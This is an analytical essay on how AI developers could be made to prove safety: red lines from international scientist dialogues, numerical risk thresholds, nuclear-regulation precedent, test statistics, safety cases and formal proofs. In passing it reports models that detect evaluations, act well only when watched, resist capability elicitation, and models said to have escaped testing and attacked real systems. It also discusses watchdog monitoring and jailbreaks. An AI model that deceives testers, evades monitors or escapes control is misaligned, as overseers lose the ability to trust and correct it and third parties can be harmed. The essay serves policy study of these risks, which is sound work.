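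The red lines also changed. Three of the five Beijing lines had ruled out abilities, while the Shanghai lines limited behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system must never take. Developers can accept limits on behaviour more easily, because they may keep a very capable model as long as it never misuses its abilities. But it is harder to show that a model will never misuse an ability than to show that it lacks the ability, and the scientists asked for this evidence just as they reported that some systems work against the people who check them.

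The fifth and latest dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. In the full statement, which is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories call for governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release. They want these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which is firmer than anything in the Venice text about states.

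The London statement does not mention safety cases, red lines or the burden of proof. Its signatories called for leading AI countries to build up their own ability to test models, so that important judgements "are not left to developers alone". Governments would then produce more of the evidence themselves. The signatories also did not specify what would end a delay in release. If the developer has to show that release is now safe, the burden of proof remains on the developer, as in the Oxford and Venice statements, but if the government has to justify each further month of delay, the burden returns to the government. The signatories may not have changed their minds, since the London statement is about urgent protection against particular attackers and they called its measures necessary but not sufficient.

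For dangerous biological abilities, they proposed that only vetted users should have access until society has better defences, such as screening of orders for synthetic DNA. No safety case could satisfy this rule, so a developer with excellent evidence about its own model might still have to wait for those defences. That seems reasonable when the danger depends on how well hospitals and laboratories are prepared, which a developer can neither control nor prove.

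### How much is "substantially"?

The Beijing lines remain the most specific that the dialogues have produced, but two of them depend on words that nobody has defined. One is "unduly", in the line on power seeking. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book a flight and clicks "allow all" when it requests access to their accounts. The assistant then gives itself full control of their email. This crosses the red line if "unduly" means beyond what the task required, but not if it means beyond what the user authorised. Developers might reasonably prefer to go by what the user authorised and regulators by what the task required, and testing would not settle which is correct.

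The word "substantially", in the line on weapons, is hard to turn into a measurement. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices might complete a difficult laboratory task using the internet, and 15% with help from an AI model. That is a gain of five percentage points, which sounds small, but it is also a 50% increase in the success rate, which sounds large. Among trained biologists, the same model might raise the rate from 80% to 84%. To decide whether the increase is substantial, people need to know whose ability counts, at which task, compared with what other help, and how big a gain is too big.

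By 2026 this question applied to existing models. The London signatories, several of whom had also signed in Beijing, reported that AI systems give "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation over Internet access alone". Writing laboratory instructions isn't the same as designing a weapon, so a developer could argue that its model hadn't crossed the line. Someone else could argue that it had, because "substantial" is almost the same word the scientists used in Beijing. The London signatories also wrote that frontier systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, which raises the same question about the line on cyberattacks. The Beijing text could be read as forbidding several of the leading models or none of them.

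Putting the burden of proof on developers does not settle what "substantially" means. A burden of proof determines what happens when the facts are in doubt, but when the meaning of the rule is in doubt, the result depends on who interprets it. A regulator who interprets "substantially" after seeing the results can refuse any model, and the developer has no way to prepare. If the developer interprets it, the duty may amount to very little. Both need a definition before the test. A hypothetical rule could require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that biology graduates who have never worked in a laboratory succeed at a chosen task no more than ten percentage points more often with the model's help than similar graduates using the internet. An outsider could then check whether the developer had passed or failed.

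In Beijing, the scientists asked for methods of applying the red lines to be developed before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. In Venice, they wrote that the lines needed further scientific consensus. Zhang was still calling for research to define them in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The most concrete attempt that Concordia AI describes is a 2025 framework that it published with Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute with some of its scientists among the Venice signatories. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for seven areas, including hacking, self-copying and deception. An accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 leading models against them.

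Research can measure how much a model helps a novice, but it cannot settle whether the acceptable limit is a gain of ten percentage points or eleven. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong called it naive to think that verification could entirely remove politics from the technology. The Venice signatories wanted countries to recognise each other's safety assurance, which would be hard if the United States and China chose different limits. Even a shared text can differ between languages. The English version of the London statement says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

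## What did the 2024 "affirmative safety" paper propose?

The IDAIS scientists described in words what no AI system should do, but they did not specify how much danger was too much. Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed that regulators set numerical limits. Their paper, *Affirmative safety*, is dated April 2024 but appeared in June, a few weeks after the *Science* paper. Several of its authors had taken part in the earlier arguments, including Wasil, Simeon Campos, Joshua Clymer and David Krueger. Clymer and Krueger had just published *Safety Cases*.

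"Affirmative Safety" argued that anyone developing or deploying high-risk AI should have to present "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds". High-risk AI meant very capable systems that could endanger society as a whole, such as a general-purpose model that makes it much easier to design biological weapons. The paper's conclusion added evidence that developers understand how their systems work, which the quoted definition omits.

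A company could meet the definition and fail this further demand if it had an excellent safety record but couldn't explain it. To show why understanding matters, Wasil and colleagues quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights that returned safely. Feynman thought the damage was a warning, and that past success guaranteed nothing about the next flight unless engineers completely understood the problem. Regulators do, however, approve some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, because trials show what happens to patients. Trials are convincing when later patients resemble the earlier ones. It is harder to assume that a model's later uses will resemble its earlier ones, because people keep finding new uses for it.

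### How the procedure would work

1. A regulator lists the categories of risk that concern it.
2. For each category, it sets the highest probability it will accept.
3. The developer presents evidence that its development and deployment practices keep each risk below the limit.
4. The regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether the developer is managing the risks well enough.

Wasil and colleagues gave sample limits for eight categories:

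| Highest acceptable probability | Their label | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Highly unlikely | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control |
| 1 in 10,000 | Unlikely | Widespread bias and discrimination; misinformation |
| 1 in 1,000 | Somewhat unlikely | Unprecedented concentration of power; unexpected economic shock |

The paper emphasizes that the categories and numbers in its table are only illustrations. Even so, the table shows how a regulator could address Campos's complaint that Anthropic used the word "unlikely" without a number, since it defines the word as one in 10,000.

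Any such table contains judgements about how bad each harm would be. Wasil's 2023 argument weighed the loss from a catastrophe against the benefit of going ahead. By that reasoning, a limit of 1 in 100,000 fits a loss about 100,000 times the benefit, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 fits a loss about 1,000 times the benefit. If the benefit is the same in each case, the table's limits imply that an unprecedented concentration of power is 100 times less serious than a major cyberattack. Cyberattacks also have the same limit as loss of control, a category that includes human extinction. A regulator who applied Wasil's argument consistently would set a far lower limit for extinction.

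Some of the descriptions would be hard to apply. The limit for biological weapons concerns the chance that weapons made with AI "lead to a major global security risk", which is the probability of a risk rather than of an attack or a number of deaths. Two officials could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether such a risk already existed. An economic shock counts only if it comes "without adequate societal preparations", so whether a developer met this limit would depend partly on what governments did for people who lost their jobs.

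### One in 100,000 what?

Wasil and colleagues did not specify whether the probabilities in their sample limits applied per model, per year, per company or across the whole industry. They also did not give a standard of proof.

Suppose that ten developers each release five models a year for 20 years, that every risk sits exactly at the limit, and that the risks are independent. If the limit applies $n$ times over this period, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

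$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

| What the limit covers | $n$ | Chance of a catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Each developer, each year | 200 | About 1 in 500 |
| All developers together, each year | 20 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| All developers together, over the whole period | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

The strictest reading allows about a thousandth of the risk that the loosest does. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the limit would be 80,000 expected deaths under the strictest reading and 80 million under the loosest.

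The choice of unit would also affect how companies behave. A limit per model is the simplest to enforce, but it lets the total risk grow with every release. A yearly limit for the whole industry is presumably closer to what the public cares about, but a regulator would have to divide it among the companies, and each new company would shrink the others' shares.

Wasil and colleagues described how the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, classifies failures by their probability per year. They reported that a failure with a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 counts as "occasional", and only one below 1 in 10,000,000 counts as "incredible". They gave no unit for their own limits, but if those are also yearly, a "highly unlikely" catastrophe would be on the edge of "occasional" on the commission's scale. The sample objective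 that Buhl and colleagues published that October avoids this ambiguity by specifying one system, one year and at least 1,000 deaths. Its limit of 1 in 10,000,000 is also 100 times stricter than a limit of 1 in 100,000 per system per year.

### What the nuclear regulator actually requires

Nuclear power was the main example of an industry with numerical limits. Wasil and colleagues wrote that American reactors must keep the risk of deaths from accidents "below 0.1%". They explain in a footnote that this means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face, rather than a chance of one in a thousand.

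The footnote is right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical objectives in 1986, and their history appears in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025):

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
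- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from a cancer that the plant causes should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer for all other reasons.

An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these two objectives to one in two million and one in 500,000 per plant per year. Anyone who read 0.1% as the yearly probability of a prompt death would therefore think the first objective allows 2,000 times more risk than it does. Miotti and Wasil gave two descriptions in 2023. Their limit on the increase in cancer rates was close to the second objective, but their limit on the chance of any increase was wrong. Wasil co-wrote both papers, so the 2024 footnote in effect corrects his earlier error.

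The paper makes a larger error about what these numbers are for, which the footnote does not correct. Wasil and colleagues wrote that plants "must" stay below 0.1% and that reactor designs "must show" an expected rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years. But an NRC staff paper said in 2000 that the policy statement containing the safety goals "was not a regulation". The core-damage figure was a design objective in a 1983 trial version, and the commissioners left it out of the final policy in 1986. In 1990 they called it a useful benchmark, but ruled that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They used the goals mainly to judge whether their rules as a whole were strict enough. To get a licence, a company had to show that its plant complied with those rules, many of them detailed engineering requirements.

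American nuclear regulation is therefore a good precedent for putting the burden of proof on developers, but a poor one for making them prove that a probability is below a set limit. The 1983 policy also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks. The AI limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks also cover deliberate acts. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps, but nobody has such records for terrorists using a new AI model.

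The NRC also had trouble defining the risk it wanted to limit. Its 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation at each reactor, but didn't define "large". The NRC's staff worked on a definition for several years before the commissioners let them stop in 1993. A "major global security risk" would probably be harder to define, because a release of radioactive material is at least a physical quantity.

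A reasonable reply is that nuclear regulators could do without a binding limit because they had detailed engineering rules to enforce. AI regulators have very few, so a limit on the risk itself may be the only thing they can specify. Nuclear regulation has also moved somewhat in this direction. In March 2026 the NRC approved an optional licensing route, Part 53, that relies much more on calculated probabilities. But applicants using it propose their own measures of risk and their own objectives, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the regulator to set both. The Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that the new rule still has no single clear standard of acceptable safety, and that the NRC has not made its 1986 objectives binding.

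### What a developer could offer as evidence

Wasil and colleagues described three kinds of technical evidence, concerning how a model behaves, what happens inside it and how the developer built it.

For behaviour, they suggested "sandwiching" experiments, which place a model between a novice and an expert. For example, someone without medical training teaches a model to answer medical questions by rewarding the answers that look good to them. A doctor then checks whether the model learned to give correct answers or only ones that a layperson would believe. The novice represents the people who will one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. OpenAI had tried a version without people, in which a model the size of GPT-2 supervised the training of the much stronger GPT-4.

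If the doctor finds the answers honest, the developer has some reason to trust its training method. But the experiment works only where an expert knows the right answers. For a system that outperforms every expert, the developer would have to assume that the method still works. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare failures. By the earlier calculation, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

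Evidence about a model's internals matters because two models can behave alike for different reasons. One might always follow its developer's instructions, and the other only when there are signs that it is being watched. Wasil and colleagues proposed a test in which the developer must tell such models apart on questions where both give identical answers, using only tools that examine their inner workings. With two models, a developer could pick out the deceptive one half the time by guessing. They therefore suggested using perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and repeating the test in different settings. The chance of labelling all 100 correctly by tossing a coin is $1/2^{100}$, which is practically zero.

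Passing would be impressive, but the testers would have to train the deceptive models themselves to know the correct labels. A model that became deceptive by accident might differ internally, so the tool might miss it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from this kind of research that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

The paper also suggested checking whether developers can predict how a model will behave in new situations, and asking them for formal proofs about its internals. A computer can check a proof that is too complicated for any person to follow, so proofs might remain useful as models become more advanced. The difficulty is finding a statement that is both worth proving and possible to prove. Researchers had useful methods for proving that a small change to a model's input would not change its output, but nobody knew how to prove that a model would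 report what it believes.

The third kind of evidence, which Wasil and colleagues called evidence "from the training process", would come from the way a developer builds a system. They gave the example of researchers discovering a new way of making AI that comes with mathematical guarantees of safety. Companies might avoid the new method because it might well cost more or take longer than current ones, so governments might have to require it for all models above a certain level of capability. Stuart Russell had made a similar proposal to the Senate in 2023, for computers that run only programs carrying a proof of safety. This part of the proposal by Wasil and colleagues depends on a discovery, and they wrote almost nothing about the evidence a company could already supply, such as records of what data it used and what behaviour it rewarded.

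Developers would also have to show that they are competent organisations, with security against theft of model weights, a culture in which staff take safety seriously, and plans for emergencies. For safety culture, the paper borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose assessments of nuclear plants include watching how people work, interviewing and surveying them, and examining the organisation's past decisions. AI companies could be required to reach a certain score from independent assessors. Their emergency plans could include warning government officials and their own executives, and a way for the government to halt a dangerous experiment quickly.

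Wasil and colleagues did not explain how a regulator should turn this evidence into a probability. A company might do well in a sandwiching experiment, pick out 97 of 100 models correctly and get a high score for safety culture, but a regulator could not work out from the paper whether the company's risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. They acknowledged that new work was needed on what counts as evidence, but the missing link to the thresholds is a more serious gap, because the procedure depends on comparing a risk with a limit.

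### How it differed from the existing American framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had already published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, with the aim of making AI systems reliable, safe, fair, secure, accountable, explainable and protective of privacy. Wasil and colleagues thought the framework provided a useful common language but could not replace binding rules. Companies were free to ignore it, and NIST did not specify how much risk was acceptable. It also covered all AI systems, including small ones, whereas affirmative safety was only for the most dangerous.

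The "affirmative safety" paper strongly agreed with a NIST passage advising that development and deployment should stop when a system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels", for example when catastrophic risks are present. It called for a regulator to enforce this. The NIST passage doesn't settle what a company should do when nobody knows how large the risk is. The paper's own principle is stricter and would require the company to stop in that case too.

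### Did the term catch on?

A few later writers took up "affirmative safety", including Evan Murphy, another of the 2024 authors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), advises governments and companies to set limits together with other affected groups. It also advises them to "incentivize compliance through an affirmative safety approach", which is softer than requiring compliance. Raman and colleagues were also more doubtful about numbers, warning that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line. They preferred to start with "good, not perfect" thresholds that leave a margin for error.

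*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) stayed closer to the original. It concerns a hypothetical single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The project's technical teams would have to make an "affirmative safety case" before passing each of several thresholds. For sample risk limits, the report refers to the 2024 paper. Wasil and colleagues wanted a regulator to set the limits and receive the case, but here the project's own board would do both.

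Most people used the older term "safety case" for much the same idea. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes a definition under which developers must show that their product "does not exceed maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator", which is almost exactly the 2024 procedure. Other industries had used safety cases for decades, and practitioners there mostly think they work, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that they do. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that several leading AI developers referred to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but that few had adopted them in practice and experts still disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

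A safety case can argue for whatever objective its author chooses, whereas affirmative safety requires a limit set by someone else. Anthropic's later scaling policy promised an "affirmative case" once its models became good enough at AI research. The company would explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals "to acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked this down because Anthropic had not indicated what level would be acceptable.

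## Could any developer meet the demand?

In April 2023, a commenter objected to a blog post in which Akash Wasil had just argued that developers should have to show their models to be safe. The commenter wrote that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the rule would stop all development if regulators took it literally, and that if Wasil wanted a ban, he should say so. If regulators didn't take the rule literally, the commenter argued, it might produce only paperwork. A company might submit a 6,000-page "proof" that only a firm with a compliance department could write, or prove something narrow, such as that its model would never print a racial slur.

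The usual reply is that a developer has to show only that the risk is acceptable. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted safety cases to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. They asked developers to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use was below some limit, such as 0.1%. The commenter had asked whether any existing system could pass, and by this standard some could. Clymer and colleagues thought GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they wrote in 2024 that tests strongly suggested the models of the day could not develop biological weapons by themselves. So the demand was not a ban on all AI, but it could still amount to a ban on the most capable models if nobody can produce the evidence.

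### How many clean tests are enough?

Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the worst risks. We assume for now that this limit applies to each use of a model. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about $3/n$, so the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the model meets the limit.

For a company whose chatbot has millions of users, 300,000 trials is not many. But the number rises quickly if anything goes wrong:

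| Failures in the trials | Highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |

The developer also has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it can respond to one failure in 300,000 trials by continuing to 474,000, hoping for no more, a model exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%. The test can also be unfair to the developer. A model with a failure rate of one in a million, ten times safer than the limit requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials.

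The task becomes practically impossible if the limit applies to a year of use. Suppose people hold a million conversations a day with a model, and any one of them could set off a catastrophe. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000, the risk per conversation must be below about 1 in 37 trillion. To show that it is, the developer would need about 110 trillion trials without a catastrophe, as many conversations as its users would hold in 300,000 years.

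A sensible developer would therefore break the risk into parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, that its safeguards fail for one in 1,000 of them, and that one in 10,000 of those who get help go on to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 1 in 100,000. The developer can support the figure for its safeguards with only 3,000 trials in which they never fail. But no test of the model can show how many people will try or how many of those it helps would succeed. If experts have underestimated both numbers tenfold, the risk is 1 in 1,000. A developer could meet the standard of acceptable risk this way, but only if the regulator accepted estimates that depend little on testing.

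### When tests don't resemble real use

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what will happen later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. It concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, where "probably" means about 63% confidence (95% would take three million miles). But the record would no longer support that claim if other drivers got used to self-driving cars and started to drive more aggressively around them.

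People who want to misuse a chatbot change their behaviour much faster than drivers do. They look for requests that get past its safeguards, rather than sending it a random sample. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. In the invented example above, one trick that spread online could raise the failure rate from one in 1,000 to nearly 100% for anybody who had read about it.

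Some failures are too rare to turn up in testing. Carmakers have the same problem, because far more cars are driven than are thoroughly tested, and they deal with it partly through redundancy. If each wheel has its own brake system, the driver can still brake after one cable snaps. Clymer and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, in which two "watchdog" models would check the actions of a third. If each of the three fails once in every 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in every billion.

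This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If 1% of the first model's failures are of a kind that also gets past both watchdogs, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than if the failures were independent. Models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and one cleverly worded request might cause all of them to fail. Releasing a model gradually helps a developer notice when separate failures become more common, but it gives much less warning of failures that all happen at once.

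Models that recognise tests are a worse problem, because more testing doesn't help. If a model always behaves well when it detects a test, the developer will see no failures in 300,000 trials or in 300 million, however the model behaves afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, both cite evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated. Anyone who infers a failure rate from a clean result must first argue that the model could not detect the test, or would have behaved the same way if it could.

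### Four arguments for safety

A safety case can include evidence other than clean test results. Clymer and colleagues described four types of argument and explained them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

| Type of argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
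| Control | The robber is in jail | Restrictions and monitoring would stop the model |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't |
| Deference | The head of the security firm says so | A reliable AI adviser judges the model to be safe |

To make an inability argument, testers first list the ways a model, or somebody using it, could cause a catastrophe. Then they design harmless tasks that should be easier than any of these. For example, they might ask the model questions about how people make a weapon instead of letting it try to make one. If the model fails, they train it on examples of humans doing the tasks and test it again. This training should bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, including any the model is hiding. The training isn't foolproof, since the model might know a different way to do the task, and a very advanced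 model might resist the training.

Clymer and colleagues thought that developers could already argue that a model was unable to cause serious harm, and that this argument could be enough on its own if the model failed tests of dangerous abilities by a wide margin. But they expected the argument to stop working as AI became more useful. A system that could do half of the mental work in a large economy would probably also be able to earn money and copy itself across the internet. The developer would then have to argue that the system was controlled or trustworthy. Of the 16 example arguments they rated, none got top marks on all three of practicality, strength and applicability to very powerful systems.

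That October, Buhl and colleagues reached much the same view. They thought developers could make reasonable inability arguments about existing models, but saw no established methods for the other three types of argument. They advised developers to write safety cases anyway, because practice would improve the methods, and told decision-makers not to rely on the cases until the methods had improved. This is good advice for a voluntary scheme but awkward for a legal duty, because a regulator who can't yet rely on any safety case for a powerful model would have to refuse them all.

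Buhl and colleagues suggested a way to avoid such a deadlock. A developer that can't show a model is safe for every user and purpose might still show that it is safe for a particular job. A hospital's system for summarising patient notes, for example, has a limited set of users and tasks, so the developer has far fewer dangers to rule out. The rule would then restrict how companies could use a powerful model without banning it. These restrictions would cost companies a lot of revenue, and they wouldn't help much with a model that might deliberately evade them.

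Some engineers also say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. A safety case may leave out a hazard, and reviewers who concentrate on what is in the document may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would look for what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues wanted independent experts to write a risk case against the developer's safety case, "putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'", and the regulator to weigh the two. Outsiders would look for dangers, as they did under the old arrangement, but the developer would still lose if the result was unclear.

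### Could a mathematical proof replace the tests?

A proof covers every case, so the size of a test sample would no longer matter. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They pointed out that even a superhuman AI can't prove something false. Checking a proof also takes little computation, so a regulator would not have to trust the company or AI that wrote it.

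Their plan has three steps:

1. Researchers use AI to discover how to do a task.
2. They use AI again to turn what it learned into ordinary code, along with a proof that the code meets a written specification.
3. Manufacturers build computer hardware that runs only code with such a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro compared this to drug approval and wanted those who sell and deploy AI to bear the responsibility. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning such systems unless they had at least quantitative limits on the risk.

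Somebody still has to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with problems where this is fairly easy, such as stating that nobody can get into a computer without a valid password. "Harmless" is much harder to define. One of their examples was a machine for making DNA that would not work without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

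Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more flexible version. A "world model" describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system stays within the specification. The result can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a guarantee of no harm. They too wanted developers to bear the burden of proof once systems passed certain thresholds of risk or capability.

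They supported their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade, an improvement they credit to better theory. The example also supports the opposing view, because engineers built many bridges while the theory was still poor and could study the ones that fell. Karnofsky made a similar case for imperfect AI safety policies, and both arguments are weaker if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

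Hatfield-Dodds objected that even a small modern model has billions of numerical settings, far more than existing tools can usefully verify. He also thought that the world model only moved the problem, because the developer would then have to convince him that the world model matched the real world closely enough. He would rather the developer spent the time studying the dangers directly.

Andrew Dickson developed this second objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used mathematical methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but these covered only faults in the code, not a broken transistor, let alone the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.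 He was even more doubtful about biology. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that any guarantee applies only to a model of the world, but argued that the model doesn't have to be exact. It might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and if that is true, engineers can rely on it without knowing the temperature. Sensors could detect anything the model had ruled out and switch the system to a safer mode. She added that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down so others can check them.

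Her reply works well for a power grid, where engineers know which quantities matter and can measure them, but less well for a chatbot that millions of people can ask about anything. Nobody can write "the user will not be misled" as a limit on a measurable quantity, and by the time a monitor detected the damage, it might be too late to switch to a safer mode. Proofs could still protect things a dangerous AI might attack. One of Dickson's readers noted that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Proving this is far more practical than proving an arbitrary sequence harmless, though it wouldn't stop somebody from making a new pathogen.

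The British government's research agency ARIA has paid for much of this work. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so quickly that the agency dropped its plan to pay a special team to develop AI for the purpose. The technical side was therefore going faster than expected, but Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such checks had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on helping society withstand attacks, starting with secure software, rather than on the evidence a developer would need to show that its own model is safe.

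### Systems that nobody can test safely

In April 2024, six weeks before *Science* published the call for safety cases, it published a shorter article with a harsher conclusion. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, were concerned with AI systems that plan far ahead to achieve a goal. Such a system has a reason to deceive people and escape their control, because people might interfere with its plans. A developer who wants to know whether it would do so faces a dilemma:

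- If a test gives the system a real opportunity to escape, the test may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.
- If the opportunity is fake, a capable enough system may realise this and behave well.

A clean test result is therefore either dangerous to obtain or nearly worthless. Cohen and colleagues concluded that "Developers should not be permitted to build" sufficiently capable systems of this kind, and they wanted strict controls on the resources needed to make them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) summed up their concern as "the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

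Three of the five authors, Bengio, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, also co-wrote the May paper that put the burden of proof on developers. The two positions are compatible if most frontier systems can in principle meet that burden and one class can't. For that class, these scientists openly called for a ban, as Wasil's commenter had asked. But a company could still argue that its system didn't plan far enough ahead, or wasn't capable enough, to fall under the ban. A regulator would then need evidence about those abilities, which would raise the same difficulties.

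The dilemma also applies only to evidence from tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio, Russell and others published that May, proposed getting evidence by other means. The argument for an outright ban would be much weaker if the paper's methods worked on systems that plan far ahead, but so far they don't.

The first half of the dilemma was illustrated in the summer of 2026, when models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing and got into real computer systems without permission, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. One of the incidents was a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

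The incidents are also some evidence against the second half, because the models showed a dangerous tendency in testing and the companies noticed it. But Cohen and colleagues were worried about systems capable enough to wait for a better opportunity, and the incidents show very little about whether testing would catch those.

### Safe for which use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought the demand for safe models was confused. In March 2024 they argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that safety depends on where and how people use a model. A phishing email that tells someone to click a link because of an urgent deadline can look just like an ordinary email, because the trap is on the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input. A developer could ensure its model never helped with phishing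 only by making it refuse to write emails.

On this view, a developer could never show that its model is impossible to misuse, and testers who check will always find that misuse is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. Relying on them makes the developer's task harder in one way, because it has to make claims about defences it doesn't run.

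The demand in *Science* partly avoids this objection because it covered a developer's plans, including access and monitoring, as well as the model. A safety case must also specify a setting, but for a general chatbot that means almost any user and any purpose. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observed that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the conditions where it will operate. For a self-driving car, these include the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier AI mostly deals with dangers that aren't tied to a particular use, such as a model evading human control. The industries that AI safety cases took as examples therefore had an easier question to answer.

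Narayanan and Kapoor suggested asking how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. This standard is much easier to meet and often fair. If a search engine already provides the same information, withholding a model doesn't protect anyone. But regulators would need to keep the point of comparison fixed. If each new model could add 10% to the risk from the one before, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times the original, even though every developer had met the standard.

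*AI safety is not a model property* limited its argument mainly to misuse and treated it as weaker for accidents, because a model that tried to escape its developer's control would be dangerous in almost any setting. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, made the reasonable point that some safety measures belong in the model and others elsewhere, so general statements in either direction don't help much.

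Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that a company has a reason not to find out how dangerous its own model is. If it builds the best possible hacking system out of the model, it may discover a danger that it cannot fix, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing the model anyway. This favours putting the burden on developers, because not knowing helps the company only as long as a model counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise. If the company had to supply evidence of safety before release, not knowing would keep its model off the market.

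### The evidence in 2026

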